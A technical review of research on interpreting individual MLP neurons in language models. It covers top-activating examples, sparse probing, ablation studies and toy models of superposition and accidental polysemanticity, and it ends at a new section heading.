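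In one example from Llama-3.2-3B, technology stories near the middle of neuron 1525's activation range were about computer chips. Stories at the upper end were closer to business, covering subscription plans and mobile phone purchases, while those at the lower end included one about marathon runners. A language model identified these themes, but Haider and colleagues had given it the categories and the part of the range each text came from, which may have biased it toward finding a change across the range.

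They also tested the idea by setting neurons to zero, either on every text or only when a neuron's activation fell within a category's range, defined as its average activation for that category plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations. With 30% of the neurons in Llama's layer treated this way, accuracy on the target news category fell by about 93 percentage points with either method. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 66 points when the neurons were set to zero on every text and by 48 when they were set to zero only within the range. Some of that advantage is expected, because any method that interferes less often will do less damage.

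The ranges also overlap more than the paper's summary implies. When Haider and colleagues compared pairs of emotion categories in Llama, the overlap was above 75% in 42% of comparisons and below 25% in only 4%. The ranges were much more clearly separated in BERT on encyclopedia topics, where 86% of overlaps were below 25%, but that model had extra training that would tend to push categories apart. The evidence fits a gradual change in what a neuron responds to better than a separate band for each concept.

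In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) studied MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, they sampled 1,000 passages from the top 1% of its activations, sorted them into five clusters by meaning, and had a language model describe each cluster. Researchers at OpenAI had earlier labelled neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", but its clusters included quantities and periods of time, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an".

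However, the method always produces five clusters, whether or not the neuron has five meanings. Kopf and colleagues scored descriptions by how well the neuron's activation separated matching texts from other texts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average for GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single description. But when they built the clusters from random sentences, the best of five still scored 0.68, so some of the improvement comes from having five attempts. The method also doesn't examine the lower 99% of activations.

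### Stricter tests of a description

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, tried to do this for MLP neurons by using the Pile, which combines books, code, academic papers and other sources. Each set of top examples they checked came from at least two of these sources. But mixing sources is a weaker safeguard than ranking examples from each one separately, because one kind of text can still supply most of the top examples and hide what the neuron does in other text. Neo and colleagues acknowledge a version of this risk and note that they examined only the strongest activations.

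To cover a neuron's full range of activations, Oikarinen and Weng describe it as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, and fit the weights to its activations on all images. Having people judge a description across all inputs is expensive because most inputs are uninformative. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reduced the cost about thirtyfold by choosing the most informative inputs and correcting for that choice.

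A description should also predict when a neuron stays inactive, which top examples cannot test. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets. Suppose it activates on two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The description "animal" fits all three active pictures, so it scores as well as "pet" on top examples alone. But of all the pictures that fit the description or activate the neuron, the fraction that do both is 1 for "pet" and only 0.5 for "animal".

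Adding a few random texts is not enough to catch such errors. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) consider a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". If 1% of texts contain "2001", five random texts will expose the mistake only about 5% of the time. They therefore wrote sentences to test each description and searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron.

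Huang and colleagues applied this test to 300 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, chosen from the 0.6% whose GPT-4-written descriptions had scored highest on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. Only 64% of the test cases that fitted a description activated the neuron, and only half of the cases that activated it fitted the description. A neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" and to a sentence about Philadelphia, but not to "Thursday" in another sentence. The test counted any activation above zero, so some of these errors may involve activations too weak to matter.

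Finally, Huang and colleagues checked whether the neurons affected the model's output in the way their descriptions implied. For example, GPT-2 XL can correctly complete "The year after 2000 is". If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the value it takes for a different year should change the answer to match. They found little or no such effect, even for the highest-scoring descriptions. The neurons may still play a part in the answer, because many of them may represent the year together, and changing only one may not be enough to alter the output.

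## What does sparse probing reveal about single neurons?

Sparse probing starts with a feature, such as French text, and searches for the neurons that best indicate whether it is present, whereas reading top activating examples starts with a neuron and looks for a description. Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons in LSTMs in a similar way in 2018. In May 2023 Gurnee and colleagues applied a stricter version to MLP neurons, testing over 100 features in seven transformers. They found neurons in the early layers that respond to many unrelated phrases, and others in the middle layers that seem to respond to only one thing.

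### Training a sparse probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's internal activations. To build one for French, a researcher labels a set of tokens as French or not French, runs the model over them, and records the activation of every neuron in one MLP layer. A linear classifier then learns a weight for each neuron. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and predicts "French" if the total is above a threshold. In a k-sparse probe, at most k neurons can have nonzero weights. If k is 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron's activation.

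The researcher then runs the probe on new text and counts its correct and incorrect predictions:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all true cases

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed cases. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

A probe's result depends as much on the examples without the feature as on those with it. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the dataset contrasts politicians' names with random words, the best neuron may be one that responds to any person. If it contrasts them only with other people's names, a neuron that responds to everything political will do as well as one that responds only to politicians. Features of whole passages, such as language, raise another difficulty. The team averaged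 each neuron's activation over a passage, but a neuron that fires only on French nouns would also have a high average in French.

Choosing the k neurons is hard because even the smallest model in the study has 2,048 neurons per layer, which makes about 1.4 billion possible sets of three. The fastest method, mean difference, compares each neuron's average activation on tokens with the feature to its average on tokens without it, and keeps the k neurons with the largest differences. It scores each neuron separately, so it may select neurons that all carry the same information. Adaptive thresholding starts with a classifier that uses many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains, and repeats until k remain. Optimal sparse probing searches over sets of neurons and can prove that no other set of the same size would fit the training data better.

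The proof of optimality is limited in practice. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues restricted the optimal search to the 50 neurons in a layer with the largest mean differences and stopped it after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached for larger k. The search also improved little on choosing neurons by mean difference alone. Averaged over models and features, the best single neuron by mean difference had an F1 score of 0.832, compared with 0.831 for the optimal search. With eight neurons, the scores were 0.890 and 0.902. Choosing by mean difference took 0.3 seconds, while the optimal search took 53. Eight randomly chosen neurons still reached 0.755, so some information about a typical feature is spread across much of a layer, as Donnelly and Roegiest had found for sentiment in an LSTM.

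### Two objections to ranking neurons

The optimal search was partly a response to Antverg and Belinkov's *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021). They studied two multilingual transformers, M-BERT and XLM-R, and used "neuron" for each of the 768 coordinates of a layer's output vector, not for MLP neurons. Their criticism applies to both kinds of neuron.

Earlier studies had often used the same classifier to rank neurons and to test the ranking, so a high score could come from a good ranking or just from a good classifier. Antverg and Belinkov tested each ranking with two different classifiers, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In almost half of these combinations, the top-ranked neurons did better than random ones, and random ones did better than the bottom-ranked, as expected. In the others, one classifier using a random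 or even a reversed ranking beat the other classifier using its own best ranking. One of the two classifiers also tended to memorise which words went with which label, so its accuracy partly reflected memorisation rather than information in the neurons.

A probe's score can reflect what the classifier learned rather than what the neurons encode. Gurnee and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training the same type of classifier on every selected set of neurons, so differences in score came from the selection. A classifier with only a few inputs also has little capacity to memorise its training data.

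The second objection was that a probe may find information the model contains but doesn't use. To test for use, Antverg and Belinkov altered the top-ranked coordinates and checked whether the model's predicted word changed only in the relevant attribute, as when "makes" becomes "made". Setting coordinates to zero was a poor test, because in layer 2 they could usually zero about 400 of the 768 without changing the output. Moving coordinates towards their average value for the opposite attribute worked better. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving 50 coordinates produced the right word in the wrong gender in 37% of predictions, while zeroing 50 never did.

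Ranking by mean difference usually gave lower probing accuracy than the other two rankings, but it was usually the best at finding coordinates that changed the model's output. A better probe score therefore does not guarantee that a neuron has more effect on the output, even when the probe is restricted to k neurons.

### How a good score can hide other meanings

An invented example shows how much a neuron's scores depend on the test text. Suppose a collection of one million tokens contains 500 cases of some feature. A neuron fires on 475 of them and on 475 of the other 999,500 tokens. Its recall is 475/500 = 0.95. Only half of the tokens it fires on are cases of the feature, so its precision is 475/950 = 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.66.

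Now suppose a researcher tests the neuron on the 500 true cases and 500 tokens drawn at random from the rest. Only about one in 2,100 of the other tokens activates the neuron, so about four times out of five the random sample will contain no token that does. Precision is then 1 and F1 is 0.97. The neuron looks almost monosemantic, even though the 475 false alarms could come from many unrelated topics.

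Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, would not reveal the problem even on the full million tokens. The neuron makes 25 + 475 = 500 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.95%, the same as that of a neuron that never fired.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures on neurons in vision and language models. They took the concept that best matched each neuron and corrupted its labels, either by deleting half of them or by adding as many wrong ones at random. A reliable measure should give a lower score after either change. The F1 score fell for 94% of neurons when labels were deleted and for almost all when labels were added, while accuracy fell for only 24% and 70%. Measures failed mainly because many concepts are rare.

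The same tests show that a good measure does not correct for a skewed sample. The correlation between a neuron's activation and the concept passed both tests when the inputs were a fair sample. When half of the inputs were those that activated the neuron most strongly, the correlation detected the extra labels for only 60% of neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues scored neurons by F1 on datasets far more balanced than ordinary text, with the feature present in between 11% and 50% of the examples. A neuron can therefore have a high F1 even if many of its activations in ordinary text are on something else. One neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, yet paper titles made up less than half of all its activations. The rest were on section titles, so the neuron probably responds to headings in general and may well be monosemantic. Its F1 would have been just as high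 if the rest had been on unrelated text, such as recipes.

### Early layers: many phrases per neuron

The study used the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from 12,288 to 524,288 MLP neurons. The features included human and programming languages, parts of speech, capitalisation, elements of LaTeX documents, and facts about people, such as their occupation.

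To look for superposition, Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 two-word phrases that mean something different from their separate words, such as "prime factors", "blood pressure" and "social security". For each phrase they collected 2,000 passages that ended with it and 8,000 that ended with only one of its words in the same position, such as "social media" for "social security". Many neurons in the early layers distinguished the two groups almost perfectly.

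On a wider range of text, totaling 300 million tokens, the same neurons also fired on many other word sequences. Neuron 70M.L1.N111 (neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model, counting layers from 0) responded to "prime factors" and to the fragment "International Coven", among much else. In a set of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who read only those 20 examples would have missed nearly everything else the neuron responds to.

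If each neuron responds to so many phrases, the model must distinguish them some other way. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fired on "social security" and usually did not fire when only one of the two words was present. Each also fired on unrelated text, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other sequence they observed.

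As a made-up example, suppose "social security" gives the three neurons activations of 3, 3 and 3. A second phrase gives 5, 0 and 0, and a third gives 0, 4 and 0. The first neuron alone is not enough to identify "social security", because it is more active on the second phrase. The three activations sum to 9 for "social security", 5 for the second phrase and 4 for the third, so a threshold of 7 on the sum picks out "social security".

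Only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so the second and third phrases cannot occur together. If they could, their activations would also add up to 9 and the method would fail. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this mutual exclusivity makes phrases unusually easy to store in superposition, and that combining tokens into phrases may be one of the main functions of the early layers.

### Is this superposition?

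Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition, because the features may simply be misaligned with the neurons. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for preferring superposition.

One argument for superposition is that models have more features to represent than neurons. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and probably knows of more people than that, most of whose names consist of several tokens. This is plausible, but it is an argument about what a model must represent, not a count of what it does. "Finding Neurons in a Haystack" defines superposition in a way that would require identifying more features than neurons to show it conclusively, but the study probed for 21 phrases in layers with thousands of neurons.

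Their other reason is a comparison with random directions. In the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the coordinates of BERT's sentence vector had failed this test. For each phrase, the team took the 50 most promising neurons in each of several early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model, and the 50 most promising random mixtures of neurons. The single neurons had higher F1 scores. Individual MLP neurons are therefore more meaningful than arbitrary directions, at least for this task, and features unrelated to individual neurons would not give this result. The team notes that the task was easy, since the probes only had to distinguish a phrase from others that shared a word with it. Usually between one and five neurons stood out, but the rest of the top 50 also scored well, so more neurons may be involved in representing a phrase than a probe needs to detect it.

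The weights provide some indirect evidence. In roughly the first quarter of layers, neurons tended to combine large input weights with large negative biases (the offsets in b_in). Gurnee and colleagues explain why this might indicate superposition with an idealised case. Place n features that never occur together at equal distances around a circle of radius r, and give each feature a ReLU neuron whose input weights point towards it. When a feature is present, its own neuron receives r², while the neurons on either side receive r² cos(2π/n). To silence the neighbours and leave an output of exactly 1, the weights and bias must satisfy

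r² (1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1

bias = −r² cos(2π/n)

With five features, r is about 1.2 and the bias is about −0.4. With 20 features in the same two dimensions, r is about 4.5 and the bias is about −19. Tighter packing therefore requires larger weights and more negative biases.

In this construction, every feature has its own neuron, and the features are crowded together in the neurons' input space. The team acknowledges this and calls the pattern suggestive, since something other than superposition might cause it. For example, a neuron that detects a two-word phrase also needs a negative bias so that neither word alone activates it.

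Some neurons in early layers are reserved for one word. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and use ReLU, so each neuron is either active or exactly zero. They looked for neurons that fired at least 95% of the time when one of a few tokens was present, and whose activations came from those tokens at least 95% of the time. The largest model had 5,351 of these token detectors, mostly in the first half of its layers. A typical one responded to variants of a single word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title".

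In some early layers of that model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Voita and colleagues conclude that early layers can reserve neurons for particular patterns because they have relatively few to represent, while later layers deal with too many fine shades of meaning to do so. This is nearly the opposite of the results from Pythia.

The two sets of results do not directly contradict each other. One study covered mainly single tokens and the other two-word phrases, which are far more numerous, and the models differ in size and activation function. The largest OPT model also has over 35,000 neurons in each layer, so 5,351 detectors are a small minority. But if most neurons in a layer are silent, a shortage of neurons is a less convincing explanation of why the others are polysemantic. Voita and colleagues point out that some of the silent neurons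 may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

### Middle layers: neurons for context

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for monosemantic neurons, which they expected to find for features that describe a whole passage, such as its language. These features affect the prediction of nearly every token, so confusing one with another feature would worsen many predictions. They can also occur together with many other features, so sharing neurons is riskier for them than for features that represent phrases.

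The search found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that fired almost only on French text, on code in the programming language Go, or on documents from the US patent office. The Go neuron, 1B.L6.N3108, fired on the word "return" in Go programs but not in other languages that use the same keyword, so it may help the model interpret ambiguous tokens. The probes had used averages over passages, but the team also checked activations on individual tokens, which ruled out the possibility that the French neuron fired only on French nouns.

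Ablation supported these interpretations. Setting the French neuron in the smallest model to zero raised the model's prediction error on French text by an average of 8% and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, which has 43 times as many neurons, ablating a French neuron raised the error by only 0.2%, an effect 40 times smaller. The similarity between 43 and 40 may be a coincidence, but a weaker effect would be expected if a larger model divides the same work among more neurons.

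Even these neurons don't match their labels exactly. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons do not fire on comments within code. Each neuron could easily still have a single meaning, but one slightly different from "French" or "code".

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, including Gurnee and Nanda, 2023) examined a German neuron in the smallest Pythia model in more detail. Fixing the neuron at its average value for English text raised the error on German text by over 10%. Part of the effect was direct, because the neuron's output vector makes common German tokens more likely. The rest went through later layers, where the model continues certain German word sequences only if the neuron has fired. Ablating the neuron more than doubled the error on a set of three-token sequences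 chosen because they depended on it.

This is some of the best evidence that a readable neuron can have a matching role in the model's computation. However, that neuron was unusual. In the same study, 229 neurons distinguished German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most of them soon lost this ability, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on predictions in either language.

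The probe also compared German text only with English text, in equal amounts. A neuron that responded to Dutch and Swedish as strongly as to German could have had the same score, so "German neuron" may be too narrow a name for some of the 229 neurons.

### Larger models

If superposition results from a shortage of neurons, one might expect larger models to have more features with their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by reducing k, the number of neurons a probe can use, from 256 to 1 and measuring how quickly the probes' scores fell in models of different sizes. On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons, but this trend varied a great deal between features.

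Features for programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew. Features for parts of speech and two-word phrases hardly changed. Some of the simplest features, such as capitalisation, were more concentrated in the smallest models.

The team suggests two processes that could move single-neuron scores in opposite directions as models grow. A larger model can learn rarer features and give some of them a neuron. It can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. A probe for "all capitals" would then need several neurons, and its single-neuron score would fall even though each neuron had become more specific. These explanations are conjectures. The experiment used the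 same labels for every model, so it could not distinguish a feature that had split from one that had spread across polysemantic neurons.

All seven models also come from one family and were trained on the same data in the same order, so the results can't show how other models change with size.

### Superposition or composition?

A similar ambiguity affects any feature that one neuron predicts badly and several predict well. Suppose a probe for athletes scores poorly with one neuron but well with five. The model might represent "athlete" in superposition, with five polysemantic neurons whose summed activations indicate an athlete. Or it could have five monosemantic neurons for five kinds of athlete, and no representation of athletes in general. Gurnee and colleagues did find separate neurons for players of particular sports. Here the activations can distinguish the two possibilities, because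 neurons in superposition would fire together, while separate neurons would each fire for a different sport.

Checking whether neurons fire together does not distinguish superposition from features that combine by "and". The same model also had neurons that tracked a person's gender and whether the person was alive. A probe for living female football players might need three neurons, one each for "living", "female" and "football". All three would fire together on such a player, as neurons in superposition would, even though each would have a single clear meaning.

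*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) calls this second arrangement composition, and illustrates the difference with coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes make 16 possible objects. A network could use 16 neurons, one for each object. With composition, it could use eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, and activate two at a time. Or it could give each object its own on-off pattern across four neurons, which is superposition in its most extreme form.

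A linear probe can find "red" in the first network by adding up the activations of the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, even though nothing in that network represents red as such. A successful probe therefore does not prove that the model has the feature. In the four-neuron network, a linear probe would fail to find most colours although the activations determine the colour completely, so information can be present even when a probe fails to find it.

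Olah also argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. If every combination of active neurons already means something, such as a blue square, no combinations are left for additional features. Superposition is possible when most combinations rarely or never occur.

Precision and recall give only partial evidence of what a neuron represents. A neuron with high recall and low precision fires on nearly every instance of a feature but also on much else. It could be polysemantic, or it could represent something broader than the label, and only its other activations can show which. In the largest Pythia model, one neuron fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Gurnee and colleagues treat this as a grammatical category that does not match the textbook one. The neurons for two-word phrases also had high recall and lower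 precision, in their case because they were polysemantic.

Looking at more activations also changed the interpretation of the athlete neurons. The team calculated each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary and found that most of these neurons responded to anything connected with their sport, including players' names. The ice hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

For some features, the team found no small set of neurons that could detect them. They hoped to find a neuron for falsehood, using a collection of true and false statements. Probes that used only a few neurons did badly, and accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that this large probe was detecting words the model considered unlikely, rather than whether the statement was true.

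### Does the model use these neurons?

Ablation provided some evidence that the model relies on the context neurons found by probing, but it provided no such evidence for the neurons that predict facts about people. Gurnee and colleagues used prompts with a few worked examples to ask the models for a person's gender and occupation and whether the person was alive. Ablating the individual neurons that best predicted these facts had very little effect on the answers. Either the model had already computed the fact elsewhere and the neurons only responded to it, or other neurons held the same information and could take over.

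Later research has shown that the second possibility is common enough to matter. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, which together make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel sound after "an". Ablating any one of them has almost no effect, but ablating all six changes the probability of the model's preferred next word, normally 0.57, by an average of 0.42.

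A probe with k = 1 in a single layer could find one of these neurons, but ablating that neuron would wrongly suggest that it plays no part. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged that their probes couldn't detect features built up over several layers. A probe trained to use as few neurons as possible also tends to leave out redundant neurons, because they repeat information it already gets from others.

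### Why monosemanticity remained unproven

Gurnee and colleagues believed that their context neurons were monosemantic but said they could not prove it. A proof would require an exact definition of the feature, which for the French neuron means deciding whether a French surname in an English sentence counts as French. Researchers would then have to check billions of tokens against that definition.

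Rare features are the biggest obstacle to showing that a neuron has only one meaning. If a neuron also responds to something that occurs once in ten million tokens, a random sample will almost certainly miss it, and averages will hide it even if the sample contains a case or two. "Finding Neurons in a Haystack" recommends looking at the neuron's strongest activations on kinds of text where it should be inactive, such as computer code for a French neuron. This could reveal a second meaning, but finding nothing would not rule one out.

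The study also does not establish how many neurons are monosemantic. Sajjad and colleagues had pointed out in their survey that probing can only find concepts that have labelled data. A search that starts from about 100 features and keeps the best-matching neurons will tend to select the neurons that are easiest to interpret. It shows that a few of the largest model's 524,288 neurons have a clear role, but provides almost no evidence about the rest.

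## Why would training make one neuron respond to unrelated things?

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in GPT-2 Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to prepositions such as "of" and "in". The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, the idea that the layer has too many features to give each its own neuron. The mixture could also be an accident of how training began, a sign that neurons are the wrong unit to look at, or even a single feature that people do not recognise.

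### The argument for superposition

Language models have a great deal to represent. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that these models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one such person would almost always be inactive. Two such people hardly ever come up at the same token, so sharing neurons between them would rarely cause confusion.

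A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Features with nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other only slightly.

The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions. Give each feature a vector of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

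w₁ = (1, 0)

w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)

w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The hidden vector is the sum of the vectors of the active features. The model reads a feature by taking the dot product of the hidden vector with that feature's vector, then applying a ReLU.

| Active features | Hidden vector | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
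| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the other two each come out as −1/2, and the ReLU removes this interference. When two are active, each comes out as 1/2 instead of 1, which the ReLU can't correct. When all three are active, their vectors cancel and the information is lost.

This matters less when the features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then 99% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one, and the readings for those inputs are correct. If each feature is active on half of inputs, that share falls to three in seven.

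Both coordinates of the hidden vector respond to several features. The first is 1 for feature 1 and −1/2 for features 2 and 3, while the second is about 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3. Rotating the axes would not give each feature its own coordinate, because two axes cannot line up with three directions. However, these coordinates are not MLP neurons, because the ReLU acts on the readings rather than on the hidden vector. The hidden vector therefore has no privileged basis and resembles the residual stream.

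The ReLU is essential to the example. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU recovers nearly all of the variation in both, while any purely linear method misses at least half in each.

### When features share a dimension

The example shows that sharing is possible, but not that training would lead to it. In September 2022 Elhage and colleagues tested this on small networks that compress a list of feature values x into a shorter hidden vector and then reconstruct it:

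h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew exactly what the features were, which nobody knows for a language model. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Each also had an importance, which is the weight of its reconstruction error in the training loss.

In one experiment, a network had to fit five features of varying importance into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. When they were inactive 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than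 it had dimensions.

A formula for the linear version explains the difference. Its loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and wᵢ is its direction. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference between those that are represented. In a linear network, an extra feature always costs at least as much in interference as it saves. With a ReLU, negative interference costs nothing as long as only one feature is active, and a slightly negative b removes small positive interference as well.

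A feature can have its own dimension, share one, or not be represented at all. Elhage and colleagues studied when each outcome occurs by training networks with two features and one dimension, varying the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. The features shared the dimension only when they were sparse, and the changes between outcomes were abrupt.

The directions also depended on which features occurred together. Features that always appeared together tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that never appeared together tended to get opposite ones. If this holds in language models, a polysemantic neuron should respond to things that rarely appear in the same place, which would help explain why they look so unrelated.

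Researchers at Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind independently reproduced the basic results. In October 2022 the Redwood group, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, described the choice between the three outcomes as the division of a limited budget. They define the capacity of feature i as the fraction of a dimension it receives:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

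In the triangle above, each feature's capacity is 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, so the three capacities add up to 2. In general, the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions, which is also 2 here.

At the optimum, moving a little capacity between features that share dimensions would not reduce the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if, right up to that limit, giving it more capacity reduces the loss more than giving the same amount to the features that share. It gets none if even the first bit of capacity would reduce the loss less than the same amount given to those features.

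Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network whose activation function squares its input. The answer depends on the kurtosis k of the features, which is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. When k is 3 or less, features never share. When k is above 3, a feature with importance v shares if

2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ

where λ is a threshold set by the competition for capacity. More important features get their own dimension, and less important ones drop out. For a feature that is active with probability p, and whose value is then spread evenly around zero, k is 1.8/p. If every feature is active half of the time, the top of the sharing range is only 1.3 times the bottom. If every feature is active 1% of the time, it is about 90 times the bottom. Many features of language are much rarer than that.

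The two groups' models show this general pattern but differ in the details. In the first group's model, a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, which never happened in Redwood's. The first model also tended to form small separate groups of features, such as pairs, while Redwood's mixed all the sharing features together. This matters for interpretability because small groups would allow neurons to have only a few meanings each, while a large group forces them to have many. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the number of features the network represented also depended on weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

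### Superposition in actual neurons

Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer to study neurons with a privileged basis. With ten features and five neurons, every neuron was monosemantic when the features were active at least half of the time. As the features became sparser, the least important features that the model represented began to share neurons, while the most important kept their own. When the features were active 4% of the time or less, a different pair of neurons represented each feature. Five neurons form ten pairs, so each neuron helped represent four features.

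This network gained nothing from its hidden ReLU, because it only had to copy its input. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network on a task that needs the nonlinearity, computing the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 neurons. The simplest solution uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Without sharing, 40 neurons could handle only 20 features this way. When the features were nonzero 30% of the time, all neurons were monosemantic. At 10%, a few neurons had begun to mix features, and at 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. This showed that the network could compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

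Between these extremes, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. For example, a neuron might have input weights of 2 for feature A and −1/2 for feature B, and output weights of 1/2 for A and 2 for B. If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which correctly adds 1 to A's output but wrongly adds 4 to B's. If B is −1, the activation is 1/2, which correctly adds 1 to B's output and wrongly adds only 1/4 to A's. A second neuron corrects the large error by pushing B's output below zero when A is present, and a final ReLU then sets that output to zero. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in a trained network.

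This arrangement could explain why many neurons in language models look monosemantic in their top activating examples but mixed at lower activations.

A layer may not be able to compute with as many features as it can store. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute the results than to store them. MLP neurons perform computations, so estimates based on storage alone may overstate how many features they can handle.

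### Polysemanticity by accident

Lecomte and colleagues (2023) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that a layer can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons for all its features, so superposition is not the whole explanation. In their account, random starting weights can assign two features to the same neuron by chance, and training then strengthens the overlap.

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* studies a network much like the first one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but adds a penalty on the total size of the activations. Under this penalty, each feature's larger weights grow and its smaller ones shrink, until the feature depends on a single neuron. This is usually the neuron that happened to start with the largest weight for that feature.

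With m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same favourite. If both have weights of the same sign on that neuron, they interfere, and training moves one of them elsewhere. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, so nothing separates them. For n features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m

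With 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula gives about 64 polysemantic neurons. With 4,096 neurons, or 16 for every feature, it still gives about four. The group's experiments over this range matched the formula closely.

The result depends on special conditions. Each training input contained exactly one feature, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. If two features sometimes occurred together, sharing would raise the loss, and training would tend to separate them. Lecomte and colleagues consider the one-feature assumption fairly realistic, because unrelated features seldom coincide. The stable overlaps also relied on hidden values that could be negative. A ReLU neuron in an MLP layer has no negative activations, so it could not combine two features in quite this way. But Lecomte and colleagues also identify noise in the neurons, besides the penalty, as a cause of sharing.

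Accident and superposition can both produce polysemantic neurons in the same layer. Removing superposition from a layer of fixed size means giving up features, but removing accidental overlaps might do the model little or no harm. A third possible cause is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, which may itself favour polysemantic neurons even without a shortage of neurons.

### Regions instead of neurons

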